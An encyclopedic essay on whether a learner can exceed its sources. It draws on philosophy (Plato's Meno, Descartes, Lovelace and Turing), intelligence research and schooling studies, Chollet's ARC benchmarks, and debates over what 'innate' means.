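# Innate and acquired cognitive capacity, and whether a learner can exceed its sources

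## What it means for a learner to exceed its sources

A learner exceeds its sources when it can do something better than the people, systems or data it learned from. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how this could happen, and psychologists and AI researchers now study it by experiment. Some pupils surpass their teachers, which is puzzling because a pupil seems able to take from a lesson only what the lesson contains.

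One such learner was a deaf boy whom researchers call Simon. His only exposure to American Sign Language came from his deaf parents, who had learned it after the age of 15 and used it inconsistently. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, tested him at seven and found that his signing was much more consistent than theirs. Another example is a chess model that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Transcendence*. They trained it to predict the next move in games between players rated no higher than 1000. It reached a rating of about 1500 when they had it almost always pick its most probable move.

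Both learners beat their sources, though perhaps in different senses of "beat", and some senses are much easier to satisfy than others.

### The terms

A source is any person, system or body of data from which a learner learns. Simon's sources were his parents. The chess model's sources were either the players or the file of their games, and the choice can matter. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes a hypothetical AI that learns to predict the journal of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind its motion. To predict the entries well enough, the AI would have had to work out how planets move. It would then have exceeded Brahe, but it is less clear that it would have exceeded the journal, since the pattern was already in the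 numbers for anyone able to extract it.

General capacity is what enables a learner to acquire new abilities across many tasks. Learned knowledge is the facts, habits and skills a learner has acquired through experience, including skills it cannot put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to say how they keep their balance. A learner's innate endowment is the set of structures and learning mechanisms it has before the learning in question, though philosophers and biologists dispute what "innate" should mean. A machine's rough counterpart to this endowment is its design and the procedure that adjusts the machine during training.

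Two more terms, inductive bias and hypothesis space, describe how a learner gets from examples to a rule. Suppose a pupil sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to continue the series. "Double each time" gives 16, while "add 2, then 4, then 6" gives 14. Both rules fit the examples, so whatever makes the pupil prefer doubling is an inductive bias. The hypothesis space is the set of answers the pupil is able to consider. A pupil who can consider only rules of the form "add the same number each time" will find neither rule, however many examples the teacher supplies. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build this limit into their mathematics in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, where the learner can choose only from a fixed class of functions and picks the one that best fits what its sources produce.

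### Two baselines

Exceeding a source's ability is different from exceeding one's own innate endowment. A girl who learns long division from a competent teacher can do something she could not do at birth, but she has not overtaken her teacher. Simon did overtake his parents, but the regularity he added may have come from learning mechanisms he was born with. If so, he exceeded his sources by using his endowment, not necessarily by going beyond it.

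If the baseline is a learner's innate endowment, every learner exceeds it in a weak sense, since nobody is born knowing long division. The disputed claim is that a learner can come to consider answers outside its initial hypothesis space, or to think thoughts that its initial concepts could not express. Evidence that a pupil outperformed a teacher does not bear on this stronger claim unless we also know what the pupil started with.

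### Four ways to exceed a source

Zhang and colleagues define exactly when a model exceeds its sources. They assign a score to every possible answer, average the scores over a set of test questions, and count a model as "transcending" its experts if its average is higher than the best expert's. The result depends on which questions are in the test, so a learner can exceed its sources on one set and fall short of them on another.

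The most modest gain is in reliability, where the learner does the same task as its sources with fewer errors. A person might gain in this way by asking five friends for directions and following the majority. A learner can also gain in range by covering more tasks than any one source does. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. It may know less about each subject than a specialist does and still outscore every specialist on a test that covers all three.

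A learner can also exceed its sources by doing tasks that none of them can do. Abreu and colleagues study this with two-hop questions, which take two linked facts to answer. They test the model on questions where no single expert in the training data has both facts. They explain how a model might succeed in terms of inductive bias. If the model favors simple solutions, and if storing single facts and chaining them is simpler than memorizing every two-hop answer separately, then the model may learn to chain facts and can then combine facts from different experts.

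The most ambitious gain is in expressive power, the range of thoughts that a system of concepts can represent. The learner acquires a concept that it could not express before, even by combining concepts it already had. A child who has only the counting numbers and then comes to think about fractions seems to be an example, but we would need an argument to show that the child's earlier concepts could not have expressed fractions.

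An invented example shows how much these tests differ. One librarian knows the birthplaces of 100 people, each born in a different town. Another knows the mayors of those 100 towns. Neither knows anything about the other's subject. A pupil studies with both and remembers 90 of the 100 facts from each. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Questions | Birthplace librarian | Mayor librarian | Pupil |
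|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on birthplaces | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 on mayors | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| All 200 of these together | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| 100 of the form "Who is mayor of the town where Ana was born?" | 0 | 0 | about 81 |

The last figure is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because the pupil needs both facts, assuming that what she forgot of one subject is independent of what she forgot of the other. She is less reliable than each librarian on that librarian's subject, but she covers nearly twice the range of either and answers questions that neither can. She has no concepts beyond those in the lessons, since "mayor of the town where Ana was born" only combines "birthplace" and "mayor". The table doesn't measure her endowment, and she may have been able to chain two facts together long before she met either librarian.

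### Meno's paradox

The oldest doubt is whether learning is possible at all. In Plato's *Meno*, written in about 385 BCE, Socrates and a young aristocrat named Meno try to define virtue and fail. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* quotes in full. The dilemma is that nobody can seek what he knows, because he already has it, or what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

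Plato's answer is the theory of recollection, which holds that the soul has lived many times and has learned everything, and that what people call learning is remembering. Socrates offers a demonstration, which Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints in an English translation. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says four feet, but finds that this gives an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and by counting halves of squares the boy works out that a square built on that line has an area of eight. Socrates claims that he only asked questions, so the knowledge must have been in the boy already.

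Few readers now accept that conclusion. In his notes on the *Meno*, on the Wabash Center's site, Cohen traces the fault to the phrase "know what you are looking for", which can mean knowing the question or knowing the answer. Someone who knows the answer has no need to inquire, and someone who does not know the question cannot begin, but most inquirers know the question and lack the answer. Socrates also asked the boy leading questions and drew the crucial line himself. Even if Socrates taught him nothing, the boy could have reasoned from things he already believed to something he had never noticed. Cohen distinguishes three things that "recollection" might show to be innate: propositions, concepts, or only abilities such as reasoning. Plato talks as if he had shown that propositions are innate, but the lesson supports at most innate abilities.

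The demonstration is also easier than the problem that prompted it. Socrates knew the answer about the diagonal, so the boy surpassed his own earlier beliefs but not his source. Meno was asking about virtue, which neither man could define. The boy's way of rejecting wrong answers can still carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows. He multiplied three by three, got nine, and saw that nine was not eight. He could test an answer before he knew the right one, and wherever such a test exists, it resolves Meno's worry about recognizing the answer. For questions like "What is justice?" there may be no recognized procedure, and Cohen takes this to be the deeper problem beneath the fallacy.

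Polanyi drew a different lesson, according to Simpson (2026) in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*. He held that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could know a problem or look for its solution. Since scientists do both, he concluded that some of their knowledge must be tacit. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowing. Bradie seems right about the paradox, since the boy's test was fully explicit, and the bicycle example is better evidence for tacit knowledge than the *Meno* is.

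A narrower version of the worry remains. Reasoning requires concepts, and perhaps no one can acquire those concepts by reasoning. Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who denied that anyone could learn a conceptual system richer than the one they already have.

### Descartes's causal principle

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes argued that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself, because otherwise the surplus would have come from nothing. He applied this to ideas as well as objects. The University of Notre Dame's *Descartes' Proof of God's Existence in Meditation Three* distinguishes formal reality, which a thing has by existing, from objective reality, which a thing has as the object of an idea. The cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as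 the idea has objective reality. Descartes compared ideas to pictures, which can fall short of their originals but never exceed them. He used the principle to argue that God exists, since he was finite and only something infinite could have given him his idea of an infinite being. If the principle also holds for pupils and teachers, it seems to rule out any learner exceeding its sources.

Descartes's principle that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect does not show that a pupil cannot exceed a teacher, because it applies to the *total* cause. A teacher is only part of what produces a pupil's ideas, along with other teachers, the world, and the pupil's own mind. Descartes allowed that he could have put together his idea of an angel from his ideas of himself, of bodies and of God, even if no angels existed. His "reality" is also a poor measure of skill. He ranks an infinite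 substance above a finite one, and a substance above its qualities, so a grandmaster and a beginner rank equally. His comparison of ideas to pictures is also weaker than it looks, because several photographs of one face, each blurred differently, can yield a portrait sharper than any of them.

The step from causes in general to the content of ideas has its own critics, and AskPhilosophers calls it the much more contentious part of the argument. Without that step, the argument requires only that a learner's gain come from somewhere. That is a reasonable requirement for any claimed case of a learner exceeding its sources, and Simon and the chess model may well meet it in different ways.

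### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have since taken this to mean that no machine can exceed its makers, because a machine does only what they know how to tell it to do.

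Alan Turing (1950) gave several answers to Lovelace's objection. He argued that Lovelace had seen no machine that learned, and that the evidence she had gave her no reason to expect one. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that no one can be certain his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. Others complained that machines never take us by surprise, and Turing replied that they often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. This is his weakest reply, since surprise depends on what the observer failed to work out, and he did not expect it to silence a critic.

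He made a stronger argument when he explained the error behind the complaint. People wrongly assume, he wrote, that as soon as they know a fact, they also know all its consequences. Working out what follows from data and rules that someone else supplied can therefore be valuable. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew how to make it search through possible lines of play, but not which moves it would find. As *If Anyone Builds It* observes, Deep Blue played much better than any of them.

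Turing's more constructive answer was to propose a machine that learns. He suggested that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program for an adult mind, so he proposed writing one for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and therefore easy to program. He offered no evidence for this guess about how small the innate endowment is. He also didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, but expected it to be faster because the experimenter could trace the cause of a weakness and pick a remedy.

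Turing also saw that the proposal might seem paradoxical, since a machine's rules of operation already fix how it will respond to any history. He granted that those rules never change, but said that learning changes less ambitious rules that hold only temporarily, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. On this view, the makers write the permanent rules and need not know what the machine will have learned by the end of its education. They still determine what the machine can learn, so Lovelace's objection partly holds.

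## General ability and learned knowledge

Turing treated the ability to learn and the results of learning as things an engineer could build separately. They are harder to separate in people, because anyone old enough to sit a test has already learned a great deal. Psychologists have tried to separate them since the early twentieth century, mostly by studying how test scores vary between people.

### Spearman's general factor

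In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their skill at telling musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others, and later researchers found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests. Spearman proposed that every score depends partly on a general factor, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to the test. If two tests depend on *g* with strengths *a* and *b*, the correlation between them should be *a* × *b*. For three tests with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlations between pairs should be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

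Factor analysis reverses this reasoning by starting from the correlations and finding the strengths that best reproduce them. A good fit shows that a single number per person can summarize much of what the tests have in common, but it doesn't show that the number corresponds to any single thing in the mind or brain.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. In his theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he later called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If one test uses a share *p* of the bonds and another uses a share *q*, their expected correlation is √(*pq*). Tests that use 64, 49 and 36 percent of the bonds should therefore correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Spearman's model can produce exactly the same correlations, so we cannot use them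 to decide between the two theories. In *A dynamical model of general intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues (2006) also simulated people whose separate abilities help one another to grow. A general factor appeared in the scores although the model contained none.

Factor analysis also detects only differences between people. Nearly every child can learn a first language, and an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not contribute to *g*. At best, then, *g* measures how people differ in general capacity, and it reveals little about what that capacity consists of.

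### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell, who had studied with Spearman, proposed in 1943 that general intelligence has two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, without relying much on prior learning. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and procedures a person has already learned. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern, mainly measures fluid intelligence, while vocabulary and general-knowledge tests mainly measure crystallized intelligence.

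Cattell's student John Horn gave a problem that people can solve using either general ability or learned knowledge. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. The rest have two legs, and half of those are barefoot while the other half wear two shoes. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x* and work out that *x* + 2 × ½(100 − *x*) = 100. A child who knows no algebra might notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each. Both methods give the same answer, so a score alone doesn't show which ability a person used.

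The best evidence for treating fluid and crystallized ability as distinct is that they change differently with age. Fluid scores usually peak in a person's twenties and then decline, while crystallized scores stay level or rise through most of adulthood and fall only after about 65. The exact ages are less certain, partly because many studies test young and old people at the same time, and these groups had different schooling.

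In Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so when two pupils sit through the same lesson, the one with more fluid ability learns more. How much each eventually knows also depends on teaching, interest and time. The theory would explain why scores for fluid ability and acquired knowledge correlate, and why people can keep their knowledge after the ability they used to acquire it has declined. It also gives one reason why a pupil might surpass a teacher, since two people can learn different amounts from the same source.

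### General does not mean innate

Cattell thought that fluid ability, which is general, was largely biological. But a general ability need not be innate, because generality is about how many tasks an ability helps with, not where it came from. Some general abilities are innate and others are acquired, and the same is true of specific abilities.

| | Innate | Acquired |
|---|---|---|
| General | Learning that one event predicts another, which newborns do with sounds, tastes and touch | Reading, which helps with nearly every school subject |
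| Specific | A newborn's sucking reflex | Knowing the capital of Peru |

Both examples in the innate column fit most definitions of "innate". Reading is the most important case because a child who learns to read becomes better at acquiring other skills. Learning has therefore increased her general capacity, in the sense relevant here.

Genetic studies don't support equating fluid intelligence with innate ability either. *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (Kan et al., 2013) pooled 23 twin studies and found that, among adults, genetic differences accounted for more of the variation on tests that depend heavily on culture, such as vocabulary, than on tests that depend on it less. We would expect the reverse if fluid tests measured the innate part of intelligence and crystallized tests the learned part. One possible explanation is that people with different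 genes seek out different experiences, and the effects build up in what they know.

### Whether experience changes fluid scores

Average scores on tests of fluid ability rose steeply during the twentieth century, whereas they should barely change in a few decades if fluid ability were innate. The rise is called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, who reported in 1987 that Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 IQ points on a matrices test between 1952 and 1982. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores rose by about four points a decade on fluid tests and about two on crystallized tests, even though crystallized tests are the ones that test learned facts.

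Genes cannot account for gains this fast. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose and later fell even between brothers, so a change in which families had children cannot explain the trend either. It is less clear that people's capacity to reason grew by 20 points, and Flynn doubted it. He attributed much of the rise to people learning habits of thought that the tests reward, such as sorting things into abstract categories and taking hypothetical questions seriously.

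School is an obvious place to learn such habits, but people with higher scores also tend to stay in school longer, so we can't tell from a simple correlation which causes which. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people, using only studies with one of three designs that reduce this problem.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year, all tests | Fluid tests only |
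|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling, after adjusting for an earlier test score | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| People whom a change in the law kept in school longer, and people whom it did not affect | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 5.1 |

A reform in Norway provided one of the clearest tests of whether schooling raises IQ. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Men took an IQ test at about 19, when they entered military service, and each extra year of school added 3.7 points on average.

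The figures in the table are not equally reliable. The cutoff studies give the largest effect, but they tested children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The studies that adjust for an earlier score can mistake measurement error for an effect of education, a problem that *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines for higher education. Suppose two teenagers both score 110, but one was unlucky that day and would usually score 115. If she is also more likely to go to university, her later lead will look like an effect of university. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a stand-in for an experiment, and estimates a gain of about 2.4 IQ points per year. That method fails if the same variants affect intelligence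 in some other way, which seems quite possible. The studies of changes in the law are the strongest of these, and they show a clear effect on fluid tests.

A higher fluid score need not mean a greater general capacity. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that knowledge can improve the strategies and test-taking skills people use on memory and reasoning tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling had raised *g*, because nearly all the studies they analyzed reported results for separate tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined that question in people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at 70. The best explanation of the data was that education had improved particular skills directly rather than through *g*.

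Attempts to train general capacity directly have mostly failed. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, correlates closely with fluid intelligence, so training it might raise fluid intelligence scores. Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) had young adults watch a series of squares while hearing a series of letters, and say when either matched the one a set number of steps back. After practicing for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days, they had improved more on a matrices test of fluid intelligence than people who had not trained. Later experiments did not reproduce the gain. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications and found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but produced no convincing gain in reasoning or reading comprehension when the comparison group also had a task to do.

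Years of school raise scores on tests of fluid intelligence, but weeks of exercising a supposedly general mechanism do not. This is probably because school teaches many methods that happen to be useful on these tests. Whether or not this explanation is right, a fluid score does not measure innate endowment.

### How fast students learn

Another way to look for differences in capacity is to give students the same kind of practice and see who improves faster. Koedinger and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, did this with 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students who used educational software for mathematics, science and languages. Their model gives each student a starting level and a learning rate for each skill:

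log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This scale allows for the fact that moving from 90 to 95 percent is harder than moving from 50 to 55.

Students differed greatly in where they started and very little in how fast they improved. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) restate the results as the number of practice attempts needed to reach 80 percent accuracy. A student a quarter of the way up the range of starting levels needed about 13 attempts, and one three-quarters of the way up needed about 4. When students were compared by learning rate instead, the corresponding figures were 8 and 7.

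Other data show the same pattern. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found it among more than 15,000 students, although all three worked for Carnegie Learning, which sells educational software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that college chemistry students with weaker mathematics started lower but learned at nearly the same rate. The Hechinger Report saw hope in Koedinger's study that "anyone can learn anything they want" with good exercises and some effort, but that goes further than the data. Koedinger's co-author Paulo Carvalho says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the software created favorable conditions, with active practice and immediate feedback. Students might differ more when they have to learn from a poor textbook.

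The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak raises two objections in *Critique of Paper*. One is that learning rates aren't similar, because students at the 75th percentile learn about twice as fast as those at the 25th. The gap appears smaller in Lee and colleagues' figures. The typical rate is 0.09 log-odds per attempt and the two percentiles differ by 0.018, so a student at the 75th percentile would learn roughly a fifth faster than one at the 25th.

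His other objection is more serious. Students had read or heard an explanation before they began to practice, and the model counts what they learned from it as part of their starting level. Skycak imagines one student who begins practice at 75 percent and reaches 80 percent after 3 or 4 questions, and another who begins at 55 percent and needs 13. Their calculated learning rates are almost the same, at 0.08 and 0.09. But if neither knew anything about the topic before the explanation, the first student learned much more from it, and the model would count this as better preparation. Skycak's evidence that this happens often is thin, because it comes from a few of his own pupils, but the measure still can't separate what students already knew from what they learned from the explanation.

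Lee and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which attempts are analyzed. Some students practiced a skill five times and others hundreds of times, and the model fits one straight line to each record. People usually improve most at the start, so a line through many attempts tends to be flatter. Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill in the 20 datasets where this was feasible. The estimated spread in starting levels hardly changed, while the estimated spread in learning rates grew in 18 of the datasets, by a median of 118 percent. They don't conclude that students learn at very different rates, because their analysis isn't the correct one either, and the data don't settle how much people differ in learning rate.

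### The view that all ability is knowledge

Some psychologists argue that ability is just knowledge, including tacit skills and habits. On this view, a "general" ability is knowledge that is useful in many areas, such as knowing how to read.

The best case for it comes from experiments in which knowledge produces results that people credit to ability. Recht and Leslie (1988) gave schoolchildren a description of part of a baseball game and tested what they remembered. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered more than good readers who knew little. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a memory skill*, trained a student who could at first repeat back about 7 digits. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group digits as running times, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a record for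 the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six, which suggests that he had learned a method for remembering digits rather than enlarged his memory. The failure of working-memory training, the effects of schooling and the Flynn effect are all consistent with this view, and Koedinger's result would be too if it held up.

General ability cannot consist entirely of learned knowledge, because something has to acquire the first piece of knowledge. A kitten that grows up in the same house as a child hears the same conversations but never learns to talk. A defender of the view can grant this and claim only that healthy people start with similar equipment and differ because of what they have learned. Aging is a problem even for this weaker claim, since older people get worse at reasoning with unfamiliar material even when they know more than they ever did. The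 claim is still reasonable for people of the same age, and the best way to test it would be to measure learning rates more accurately.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher, offered a way to separate capacity from knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a machine almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights in his formula, a system's score on one task is

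generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average of these scores over the tasks. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. Priors are the relevant information that the system has before training begins, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet expressed both as fractions of the information needed to describe the solution.

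Suppose Mia and Tom learn a card game and end up winning equally often. A good strategy takes 100 units of information to describe, and half of it goes beyond anything in their practice games, so the generalization difficulty is 0.5. Both start with 10 units from other card games. Mia receives 40 useful units in practice. Tom receives 90, because he often sees the same lesson again before he absorbs it. Mia's efficiency score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and Tom's is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, so she reached the same skill twice as efficiently.

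Now suppose that Mia had played a similar game as a child and started with 60 units instead of 10. Her score falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, the same as Tom's. The calculation includes any head start she had before the practice began, whether innate or learned. That head start is hard to measure in practice, because Chollet's units depend on the length of the shortest program that describes a solution. No general procedure can find that length, so any real test has to approximate it.

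### The ARC-AGI results

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as such an approximation. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules are meant to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which keeps priors roughly equal. The small number of examples limits experience. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, the current version, instead puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive games that it must adapt to as it plays. The leaderboard also plots scores against cost, as a measure of efficiency.

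OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games on 3 September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can keep from earlier steps. This score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize recorded 99.9 percent, the news site EconoTimes reported in October.

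The harness had made a large difference to an earlier model too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses a long record so that the model can continue. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. The settings did not retrain the model, so a low score can reflect a harness that preserves earlier work poorly, and a high score is the result of both the model and its harness.

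The results are good evidence that such a system can work out the rules of games it has not seen before and act on them, rather than only repeat stored answers. They don't measure its efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the cost in dollars covers the computing used during the test but not the priors the model acquired in training. A model that had practiced on thousands of similar games could score the same as one that had practiced on none, just as Mia and Tom won equally often.

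## What it means for a capacity to be innate

Chollet's formula treats everything a learner brings to a task the same way, whether it is the card games Mia played as a child or something she had at birth. To find out whether a learner has gone beyond its innate endowment, we have to separate the innate from the acquired, and there is no standard way to do that. The biologist Patrick Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli found 26 candidate definitions of "innate" in the work of scientists and philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Bateson and Mameli rejected most of these definitions, and a few hard cases show why.

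### Four definitions and some hard cases

The simplest definition of an innate trait, that it is present at birth, excludes sexual interests, which most people would call innate even though they appear only at puberty. The definition also counts some learned traits as innate. Newborns prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, apparently because they heard it in the womb.

It is hard to define an innate trait as one that the genes contain instructions for, because traits depend on both genes and environment. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that it makes no sense to ask how many of a six-foot man's feet of height came from his genes and how many from his food, since he needed both for every inch. Geneticists can ask how much of the variation in height within a population goes with genetic differences, but the answer changes with the population and its environment. They cannot ask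 the same about having one head, because people do not vary in that. Strictly, genes code for the order of amino acids in proteins, not for traits, which result from a long chain of causes that includes the environment. In many reptiles, the temperature of the nest determines an egg's sex, so temperature carries information about sex much as a chromosome does in mammals.

Sober suggested that a trait is innate if it emerges in all of a range of environments. Puberty fits this definition, but whether some traits count as innate depends on which environments are in the range. A gosling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, which is called imprinting. In the wild this is nearly always its mother, so attachment to the mother appears in every normal environment. But the zoologist Konrad Lorenz raised goslings that followed him instead. If the range includes those environments,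 only the tendency to imprint is innate, and the attachment to the mother is acquired. By this definition, the belief that water quenches thirst and the presence of gut bacteria would also be innate because everyone has them, even though people learn the belief and pick up the bacteria from outside.

Ariew (1999), in *Innateness Is Canalization*, looks for the process behind this sameness. The biologist C. H. Waddington had pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a hillside cut by valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into another one. Waddington called this resistance canalization, and Ariew considers a trait innate to the degree that its development is canalized. Some songbirds sing their species' song even if they grow up in silence, some need to hear a song but any song will do, and some need a tutor of their own species. Ariew ranks their songs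 in that order, from most innate to least.

The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery replied that the songs of real birds cannot be ranked on a single scale of canalization. A male cowbird's song depends little on the males he hears but a good deal on how females respond to him, while a song sparrow's depends heavily on other males. Which song is more canalized depends on which part of the environment a researcher varies, and researchers often do not know which parts matter.

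Richard Samuels, a philosopher of psychology, proposed a definition that applies only to the mind. A psychological structure is innate if no psychological process, such as learning or inference, produces it. Sexual interest at puberty counts as innate because hormones bring it on, but a gosling's knowledge of whom to follow does not, because the gosling learns it. Jerry Fodor gave the problematic example of someone who swallows a pill and finds that he knows Latin. No psychological process produced this knowledge, but it is hardly innate. Samuels therefore added that the structure must arise in the course of normal development. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, reports a counterexample to the revised definition. Depression is fairly common in adolescence and may have a purely chemical cause, but few people would call it innate.

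| Meaning of "innate" | Sexual interest at puberty | A gosling's attachment to its mother | Latin from a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at birth | No | No | No |
| Coded in the genes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Develops the same way across environments | Yes | Yes in the wild, no if people raise some goslings | No |
| Not acquired by a psychological process | Yes | No | Yes, unless we exclude abnormal causes |

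Ritchie prefers the old idea that "innate" just means "not learned". He holds that learning requires input caused by the environment and a rule for generalizing from that input. Before a young mammal has seen anything, spontaneous waves of activity in its retinas refine the wiring for two-eyed vision. The connections change according to a rule that also describes some kinds of learning, but the input comes from inside the animal, so Ritchie does not count this as learning. A pill that gave someone knowledge of Latin would be a counterexample to his definition, because the knowledge would be neither learned nor innate. Ritchie sets this case aside because no theory of normal development includes such a pill. His definition is therefore a poor general one, but it is good enough for comparing theories about what learners start with.

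### The case for dropping the word

Griffiths thinks scientists would do better to drop the word "innate" and name the specific property they mean. People use the word for traits that experience cannot change, for traits typical of a species and for traits with a biological function. A trait can have one of these properties without the others, but a researcher who has shown that it has one may assume that it has the rest. Griffiths and his colleagues gave people descriptions of birdsong that varied the three properties separately, and each on its own made people more willing to call the song innate. A later survey found that scientists answered much as other people did, although few scientists took part.

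The philosopher Fiona Cowie argued that a vague concept can still lead to good research, citing the study of language that Noam Chomsky began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a large body of research isn't necessarily good research. For example, psychologists in Britain and the United States published more than 600 works on instinct between 1900 and 1920, and few people cite them now. Northcott and Piccinini's *Conceived This Way* defends the concept by redefining it. They call a trait innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it.

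Griffiths's advice is easy to follow here. To decide whether a learner has exceeded her endowment, we need to know which capacities she had before the learning in question and whether she acquired them through earlier learning. An unlearned starting capacity need not be present at birth, universal or hard to change.

### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Everyone in the current debate accepts that a baby needs some unlearned traits to learn anything. Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, argue that the dispute is about the nature of these traits. Empiricists believe that a few general-purpose learning systems account for most learning. Nativists, whom Laurence and Margolis call rationalists, believe that there are many systems specialized for subjects such as language, objects or other minds. The two views are ends of a scale, and Laurence and Margolis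 defend a position well toward the nativist end.

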